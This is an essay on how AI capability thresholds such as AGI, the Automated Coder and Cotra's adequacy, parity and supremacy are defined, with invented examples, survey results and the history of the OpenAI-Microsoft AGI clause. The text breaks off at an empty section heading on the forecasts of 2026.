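# AI capability thresholds for transforming research and the economy: performance, speed and autonomy as separate tests

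## What a capability threshold is, and the three tests inside it

A capability threshold is a stated condition on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or on the effects of its use, that an observer can judge to be met or unmet. "AI translates contracts as well as a certified translator" is a condition on what AI can do, and "AI has doubled the rate at which new medicines reach patients" is a condition on its effects. Forecasters, AI companies and lawmakers use thresholds to mark in advance the point at which AI would begin to transform scientific research or the economy. The familiar names for that point do not define it precisely. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, lists eleven terms for such milestones, from "human-level AI" to "superintelligence", and notes that some people avoid the most common one, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), because it is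 so ambiguous.

### What a threshold is for

A prediction that "powerful AI" will arrive by some date can't be tested unless it specifies what would count as powerful AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, some credit for making predictions, but argues that they should be more precise and sets out a version that events could prove true or false. The wording matters more the nearer the event seems. Ajeya Cotra, in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, meaning the time within which they think the event is as likely as not to happen. The same forecaster can therefore answer "two years" under one definition and "five years" under another.

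Rules need thresholds for a different reason. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would follow if AI took over AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Progress might then accelerate until years of advances fit into months, which they call an intelligence explosion. Ordinary policymaking could not keep up, so they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Someone must first show that the condition for activating a measure has been met, which can be hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible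 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold would be a weak basis for a legal duty if a well-informed reviewer could say only that it had plausibly been crossed.

### Two definitions, twenty years apart

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered one of the fuller definitions in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he calls "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". The essay is about what could happen in those five to ten years. Its definition is a list of separate properties:

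- In ability, the system exceeds a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has every channel open to a person who works remotely, such as text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and through a computer it can operate laboratory equipment and robots.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, as a capable employee would, with questions where something is unclear.
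- It works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.

Amodei repeated the list in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where it marks the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns". The same threshold now serves as both the starting point for timing AI's benefits and a warning about its dangers.

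The list describes a system that has all the properties at once. It doesn't cover a system that has the ability and speed but still needs close human supervision, or one that can work alone for weeks but costs more than anyone will pay. Amodei also doesn't expect effects to follow directly from the properties, because cells grow at their own rate and clinical trials take years. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help. A bottleneck is a step that stays slow and so limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

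Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford University, had proposed a much simpler "employment test" in 2005, which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. He meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. A program passes the employment test if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson's examples, taken from a public list of job classifications, included financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, and marriage and family counsellor. He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and his reply was that human-level AI means doing exactly that.

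Nilsson's wording covers only performance. It does not limit how long the machine may take to wash the dishes or how much it may cost to run, and it does not rule out a supervisor. The word "acceptably" could imply some of these limits, since no restaurant would accept a dishwasher that cleaned one plate an hour. But whether a machine passed would then depend on what each employer finds acceptable, and the definition does not specify what to measure.

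### Performance, speed and cost, autonomy

Amodei's list and Nilsson's omissions suggest three tests, each of which a system can pass or fail independently of the others.

An AI passes the performance test if its output is at least as good as that of a named group of people on named tasks. The result depends on both the group and the tasks, and definitions differ widely on the group. AISafety.info defines "human-level AI" as AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve. Amodei compares AI with Nobel laureates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "superintelligence" as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

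The speed and cost test asks whether AI finishes the same work in less time or for less money than a worker. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, separated this test from performance by distinguishing human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and held that the second matters more for questions such as job losses. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute also quotes, was concerned about machines that do almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage. Amodei's millions of copies also fall under this test, because the number of copies a company can run depends on what each one costs. When Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If they cost a thousand times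 as much, the same computers would sustain the equivalent of thousands of researchers.

The autonomy test is whether AI can carry work through without waiting for people to direct, check or approve it. Late in his career, Nilsson made a related distinction in *The Future of Work* between "strong AI", which aims to automate every task that humans can perform, and "weak AI", which aims only to help them. Autonomy is a matter of degree. Amodei's system may ask for clarification, and it would be far more autonomous if it asked a question once a week than if it asked one every minute.

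### Three invented systems

An invented example shows how an AI system can pass two of the tests and fail the third. An insurer's office employs forty clerks to settle claims. A laboratory employs a dozen chemists to develop battery coatings, and each new coating spends a week on a test rig. Three AI systems are on sale, each named for the test it fails: Costly fails on speed and cost, Supervised on autonomy, and Unreliable on performance.

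| Who settles the claim | Time per claim | Cost per claim | Clerk's time per claim | Wrong settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 60 minutes | $50 | 60 minutes | 2 in 100 |
| Costly | 4 hours | $200 | none | 2 in 100 |
| Supervised | 13 minutes | $11 | 12 minutes | 2 in 100 |
| Unreliable | 1 minute | $1 | none | 10 in 100 |

The office has no reason to use Costly, because it costs four times as much as a clerk for the same result. The laboratory might pay even ten times a chemist's wage to use it for a few weeks a year, if it had a problem worth millions to solve or needed a skill it could not hire.

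Supervised needs a clerk to check each claim, which takes twelve minutes. Forty clerks can now settle as many claims as two hundred did before, or eight can handle the old volume. A faster version would add almost nothing, because the clerk's check is the bottleneck. The chemists gain less, because the rig still takes a week and they have to understand a plan for an experiment before they can judge it. If that takes half as long as writing a plan, their planning goes at most twice as fast.

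Unreliable saves the office $49 per claim but settles eight more claims in every hundred wrongly. It therefore saves money overall where a mistake costs the insurer less than about $600 on average, so the office would use it for lost-luggage claims and keep its clerks on house-fire claims. In the laboratory, its usefulness depends on how easily the chemists can recognise a bad idea. If they have a good computer simulation, they can let Unreliable propose ten thousand coatings and test the best five, so the poor quality of its average proposal hardly matters. Without a simulation, they spend a week on the rig testing each poor proposal.

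None of these systems meets a threshold that requires passing all three tests. Yet Supervised could eliminate four in five of the clerks' jobs, while Costly would leave the office unchanged.

### Labour uplift and pace of progress

Some definitions skip the separate tests and look at the combined effect on output. Two quantities serve for this, and people often confuse them.

Labour uplift is the factor by which people would have to speed up, without AI, to get the same work done as they do with it. Supervised gives the claims office an uplift of five. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to measure something close to this in research. METR randomly assigned participants an older or a newer AI model and gave them all eight hours of active human time to make the same piece of model-training code run faster. It then asked how soon the people with the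 newer model reached the result that the others had after eight hours. If they took four hours, the uplift would be two, relative to the older model rather than to no AI.

The factor depends on what one measures and which work one includes. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) tried to measure gains in value rather than speed, since the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people work on. For example, a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard saves the hours it would have taken to build by hand, but might never have thought the dashboard worth those hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presumes that uplift is higher for coding alone than for AI R&D labour as a whole.

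An uplift of ten also differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would achieve less because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of ten to a "time warp bubble" in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside.

Pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve per year on a fixed measure, compared with an earlier period. Labour is only one driver of it. Cotra's post treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If each has been doubling once a year, capability has been doubling twice a year. For AI to raise that to four doublings by improving software alone, software efficiency would have to double three times a year instead of once. If software had accounted for two thirds of past growth, it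 would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

Better software comes from researchers and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the two inputs matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Software progress at two to three times the old rate then requires four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. The model is very simple, as Cotra says, but the gap between labour uplift and the overall pace of progress is large whichever one you start from. Under the same assumptions, if software and computing power contribute equally to overall progress, doubling labour would raise the overall pace by only about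 a fifth. The pace can also rise without any labour uplift if a company buys computers faster than it used to.

### Four views, and where they part

Views on the threshold fall into four groups. The first holds that AI crosses it by matching people task by task, as in Nilsson's test. The second asks what would happen if the people left. Cotra's "adequacy" is the point at which machines could just barely keep a sector going alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to research staff with the Superhuman AI Researcher. The third group looks only at the pace of progress, and Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of that pace that is plausibly due to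 AI. The fourth denies that any threshold marks the change. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

People who define capability thresholds disagree about whether anyone can measure human-level performance. A threshold based on matching humans task by task requires that measurement, but existing tests may be inadequate. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that exams designed to distinguish between people can mislead when given to a machine. Advocates of a test that imagines removing people avoid the problem by asking whether a company would rather lose its staff or its AI.

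The choice to replace people with AI also depends on price and speed. AI can match the quality of people's work without being faster or cheaper, so whether it is faster and cheaper is a separate dispute. Whether people still limit the pace of the work is also disputed. That question is decisive if the threshold requires AI to replace the whole staff, but secondary if the threshold measures only the rate of progress, since a laboratory could double its rate while people were still busy supervising.

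People still disagree about whether a threshold for research is also a threshold for the economy. Chan and colleagues think AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Work in a claims office has fewer such measures, and the work of a roofer's helper is not digital.

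## The view that the test is matching people task by task

### The case for comparing tasks

Nilsson's employment test left out speed, cost and supervision, but evaluators could actually run it, and later definitions have tried to keep that merit. The Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database of American occupations, already lists the tasks that make up each one. An evaluator can take a task from the list, give it to an AI and to a person who does it for a living, hide which result came from which, and ask someone else in the same occupation to grade both. Other evaluators can repeat the comparison with different judges, or a year later with a newer model. They don't have to decide whether the AI understands its work, or wait for it to replace workers, to get a result.

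Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned some of these merits into principles in *Position* (2023). They argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it has been deployed, since a company may hold back a capable system for legal or social reasons. They add that an evaluator can easily show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Thresholds defined by effects lack this advantage. A jump in economic growth, for example, would confirm a transformation only once it was under way.

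Comparing AI with people task by task requires choosing the people, listing the tasks and deciding how much of the list the AI must pass. Existing definitions differ on all three.

### The definitions and their conditions

OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets tests for performance and autonomy but not for speed or cost. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and "most" could refer to wages, hours or kinds of job. A system that did all office work and no manual work might pass by one of these measures and fail by another. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value, and that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it.

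AI Impacts has used a stricter wording in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The definition covers performance, cost and autonomy, but not speed. Requiring "every task" also sets the threshold very late. AISafety.info expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others, and the tasks it does well may be enough to transform a field before it meets this definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, used a looser version, in which machines must do more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in O*NET better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This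 version drops the condition on cost but specifies the people, the tasks and the share. Fixing the year stops the standard from rising as workers start to use AI themselves.

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a series of "Levels of AGI". A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach its percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023 the team placed ChatGPT at the lowest AI level, "Emerging", because it was Competent only at some tasks, such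 as short essays and simple coding. They declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass, but expected it to be very high and probably not 100%, since people also perform better on some tasks than others.

Their scheme rates autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Neither scale includes speed or cost. Greater capability makes the higher grades of autonomy possible, but designers and users decide which grade to use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, also covers an argument that developers can design autonomy independently of capability. If so, one can infer little from a performance result about how much supervision will remain. The insurer in the earlier example might keep a clerk checking every claim even if Supervised could settle them correctly alone.

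Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult and test abilities instead of jobs. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of studies of how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. It gives them ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
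- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The speed component covers simple operations such as reading, copying text, doing sums and reacting to a signal, so it does not measure how long a job takes. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value and caution that the score does not directly predict automation. To describe automation, they define two other kinds of AI, either of which could arrive before or after AGI. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. "Recursive AI" carries out all of AI R&D without human input.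 Their definition of AGI is therefore not meant as a threshold for transforming either research or the economy. It also has no clear autonomy test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates families of AGI definitions, notes that this one does not state whether performance in response to a person's prompts is enough.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that depends on adequate performance across all the abilities. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them up, drops GPT-5 from 57% to zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing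 the full profile alongside the total. But the dispute concerns only the distance to the threshold, since at 100% every ability has full marks and the weights no longer matter. A bigger problem is that "a well-educated adult" understates the standard, because full marks represent mastery of every area tested, which a college degree does not guarantee.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast a milestone with a much shorter definition. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must equal or surpass the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition sets a very high standard, but only for performance. As worded, a system could meet it even if it cost more than the experts or needed one of them to direct it.

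The most detailed conditions come from a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This limit is generous enough to include Costly, which costs four times as much as a clerk and which the claims office would not buy.

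| Definition | Compared with | On which tasks | Speed and cost | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "humans" | most economically valuable work | no condition | "highly autonomous" |
| HLMI | human workers | every task | must be cheaper | "unaided" |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | median skilled adult | most cognitive tasks | no condition | separate scale |
| *A Definition of AGI* | well-educated adult | tests of ten abilities | speed on simple operations only | no clear condition |
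| TED-AI | top experts | virtually all cognitive tasks | no condition | no condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | at most five times the human cost | no condition |

### Tasks or occupations

Readers may interpret even a definition that covers all three tests in different ways. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The 2,778 respondents had all published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. For each milestone they were asked about, they gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates they report are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%, which are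 often mistaken for the median respondent's answer.

The survey had two questions about human-level performance. One, answered by 1,714 respondents, used the HLMI wording about every task. The other, answered by 774, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The two earlier surveys used the same pair of questions. The first was the 2016 survey of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

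| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The date forecast for all occupations should then be no later than the date for all tasks. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also answered the occupation question, but not the HLMI question, after a series of others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. According to the 2024 preprint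 by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, the most common answers to the question about the last jobs were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.

The preprint offers two further explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have assumed the occupation question included adoption, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contains the second misreading. It describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey explicitly excluded.

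Respondents may also have been right to treat an occupation as more than its listed tasks. A claims clerk settles claims, but also notices that six of them came from the same garage, decides which claims can wait and answers for mistakes. A task list may omit all of that, while the word "clerk" brings it to mind. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much from how the questions were asked. Presentation alone can have a large effect. For the same definition of HLMI, respondents asked to give years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

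A threshold based on tasks therefore needs to specify whether it includes the work of connecting them. Otherwise two experts can accept the same definition and disagree by decades about when AI will meet it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition reduces this problem by requiring 90% of the tasks within every occupation. But its forecasting question is about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the outcome still depends on how the members interpret the definition.

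Although the 2023 dates are now old, in early 2026 the review of the field still treated that survey as the most recent large one. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030, twenty years earlier, among people who took its 2025 forecasting survey, with HLMI narrowed to cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes that group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040 and worry about its consequences. Because both the definition and the respondents differ,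 comparing the two medians cannot show how much of the twenty-year gap is due to the definition.

### Whether current AI already qualifies

Some researchers think AI has already reached human level, which would make the forecasts irrelevant. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made this argument in the journal *Nature* in 2026, and Erika Johnson describes it in an article for the university. The four researchers define general intelligence as strong performance (depth) across many domains (breadth). They reject requirements that no human meets, so AI need not know everything or master every field. They also argue that AI doesn't need a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that errors don't disqualify it, since people have false memories and biases.

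The remaining evidence falls into increasingly demanding tiers, much like the evidence people use to judge one another. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several domains. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have passed the first two tiers, and that we would credit a person who had done so with general intelligence.

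Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made an earlier version of the claim in 2023, arguing that the models of that year were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a system writes code or does mathematics unreliably. That reply has less force against Chen and colleagues, who require depth and cite expert performance.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a better reply. If the standard is a well-educated adult, AI must match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 fell short. Both sides agree that AI is uneven but disagree about whether strengths can make up for gaps. Chen and colleagues can say that every person has gaps, but well-educated adults don't normally have an inability to store new memories, which would prevent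 most people from holding a job. By that standard, the reply succeeds for GPT-5, the newest system in the 2025 results, but it doesn't settle the question for models released since.

The suspicion that critics raise the standard whenever AI reaches it has some basis. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and hardly made the news. This is a good reason to write a definition down before the results come in, but it doesn't make an old definition useful for a new purpose. Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible products of intelligence and hold that autonomy does not add to it, so Costly and Supervised could both qualify under their definition. They may be right about intelligence, but forecasters can't use a threshold that AI has already met under that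 definition to predict when research or the economy will change.

### The clause in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of AGI, because they would end once OpenAI achieved it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI publicly, but Willison (2026), who traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that a contract needs something more concrete than "most economically valuable work".

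In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is easier to measure than the charter's definition, but it doesn't test performance, speed or autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues note that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions without being generally intelligent. A system could also match people at every task and earn little if competitors sold something similar for less.

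In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Much of the agreement no longer depended on the declaration, though Microsoft's exclusive rights still did. It was unclear how the panel would decide, a question Scientific American raised at the time. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

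Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison reads the quoted phrase as ending the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

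Over seven years the parties went from a comparison with human workers to a profit figure, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. Microsoft says the new terms offer "greater predictability", which fits the view that nobody had found a definition of AGI reliable enough for that much money to depend on it. But the same amendment let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers, so the companies had other reasons to renegotiate.

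## The view that the test is what happens when people are removed

Substitution tests measure AI capability by how far an organisation's output would fall if it lost its people, or if it lost its AI. They don't use a list of tasks, because a list can leave out part of a job. When an insurer dismisses a claims clerk, all of the clerk's work stops, including whatever a list would have missed.

A substitution test also doesn't require anyone to choose weights for different abilities, the point on which Reynolds criticised Hendrycks and colleagues. Each ability counts for as much as the output depends on it. If an AI is superhuman at nine steps of a job and hopeless at the tenth, it produces nothing by itself when the tenth step is indispensable, but does very well when the firm can skip that step.

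Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 definition of "full automation of AI R&D" is a test of this kind. AI meets it if firing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow the company's progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary", since changing it would make the milestone easier or harder to reach. In April she described three stages that don't require picking a number.

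### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Until now, removing people from any major sector of the economy would have stopped all of its output. Farmers today have combine harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work tomorrow, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve, just as in the year 1000. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can first produce some of its output without people, even if they do it badly.

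A field reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing all the people. At that point, people may still be much better than AI at important parts of the work. The field reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as already happens in chess. A human paired with a computer can draw against another computer by accepting every move the machine proposes, but leaving the human out gives the most wins per dollar.

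These stages amount to comparisons of what the sector produces with people and AI together (B), with AI alone (A) and with people alone (P).

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | A is more than zero |
| Parity | A is more than P |
| 25% rule | A is more than three quarters of B |
| Supremacy | A is more than B |

Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI, 40 with AI alone and 10 with people alone. Losing the people would reduce its progress by 60% and losing the AI would reduce it by 90%, so the laboratory has reached parity. It is still far from meeting the 25% rule, which Cotra meant to describe AI somewhat better than parity.

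The two losses in this example add up to 150%. They would add up to 100% only if A and P together equalled B, which happens when people and AI neither help nor hinder each other. Usually each makes the other more productive. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. In the invented claims office, removing Supervised cuts output by four fifths, and removing the clerks cuts it to zero, because the clerks must check everything before it leaves the office.

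The two losses can also add up to less than 100%. If the battery laboratory had an AI that planned experiments as well as its chemists do, and the test rig still took a week per coating, the laboratory could lose either planner and test just as many coatings. So neither loss measures the share of the work AI is doing. A company whose AI writes nine tenths of its code might still stop working without its engineers.

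### Research first, then production

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers the chips, the factories that make them, the makers of the factories' equipment, the power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems.

In April 2026 she thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in research. If agents replaced every researcher and engineer, she thought they would likely get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, because agents could already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave them notes. Tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might, over some years, advance the field a little.

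In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. She expected parity to bring a large jump because the leading companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Counted from April 2026, her forecast is roughly two years to adequacy, four to parity and five to supremacy, so choosing a later milestone at least doubles the wait. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote in March that software predictions she had made on 14 January already felt much too conservative.

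In Cotra's account, AI reaches supremacy in production after it reaches supremacy in research. AI that had reached research supremacy would learn new skills, such as mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and putting the AI to work in enough places. At production supremacy, Cotra thinks, involving people would hinder almost any physical goal whose achievement an outsider could verify, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft.

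In January 2026, Cotra described a related milestone in Planned Obsolescence: a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Without people, it would have to repair its power supply, replace worn-out chips and eventually find new raw materials. She thought AI would more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

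Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is about the last few tasks to be automated. Lee expects robots to do 99% of many jobs, with a person still needed on site for the other 1%, at a particular mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole. Those people would number in the tens of millions. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough, and that weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population needs and how much expertise they must have, will probably matter more for policy. Lee agrees that AI might be able to direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replace them. The result of a test that removes everybody therefore depends heavily on the task that is hardest to automate, even if that task is a tiny part of the work.

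### From the superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project began with exact figures and later loosened them. Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that meets two conditions. A company could use 5% of its compute budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and those agents would, on average, complete coding tasks at thirty times the speed of its best engineer. The tasks include everything needed to run experiments in any researcher's field, but not choosing the experiments.

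For a company with 1,000 research engineers, this means 30,000 agents running on a twentieth of the company's computing power, each finishing a month's work in a day. The definition does not mention supervision, but most of the work would have to go unchecked, because no engineer could review their share of thirty months of work a day.

The multiples lengthened the forecast less than their size might suggest. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated separately how long it would take, at the 2024 rate of progress, to get from AI that does the work at human cost and speed to AI that meets the full definition. Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6, while professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch gave 13.5. Lifland's 80% range was wide, from one month to four years.

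The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder (AC) and dropped the multiples. The new test is parity in coding. If an AC arrived at the company today, with 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done alone as the current human coders would without AI. The 2026 updates express this test as the company's choice between its engineers and its coding AI.

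The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must be an AC and also have research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must be worth as much to the company as a staff in which every researcher was as good as the best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power for this, less than the allowance for coding, because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. An earlier definition required SAR to match the best researchers if there were thirty times as many of them, each working thirty times as fast. By November 2026, SAR was compared with a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

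The model's definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) adds conditions to the short form, which sounds like a pure performance test. The AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at the same time using half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do all of them at once.

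### How one choice combines the three tests

An employer choosing between staff and AI has to weigh quality, speed, cost and supervision together. Poor or slow work lowers the value of keeping the AI. Cost matters because computing power is capped, and autonomy matters because nobody is left to approve anything once the staff have gone.

Of the three invented systems, Costly could use the clerks' old budget to settle a quarter as many claims as they do. It is adequate but short of parity, which it would reach if its price fell by three quarters. Supervised settles no claims without clerks, so it isn't adequate at any price. Unreliable is a better choice than the clerks only where mistakes do little harm.

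This spares forecasters from deciding how much speed makes up for how much error. But a "no" doesn't show what the system lacks. Costly and Supervised both fail the employer's choice, although Costly could pass after a year of falling prices, while Supervised needs a different kind of ability. The choice also misses large effects short of replacement, such as the jobs that Supervised could eliminate even though the office would rather give up Supervised than all its clerks.

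### The forecasts of 2026

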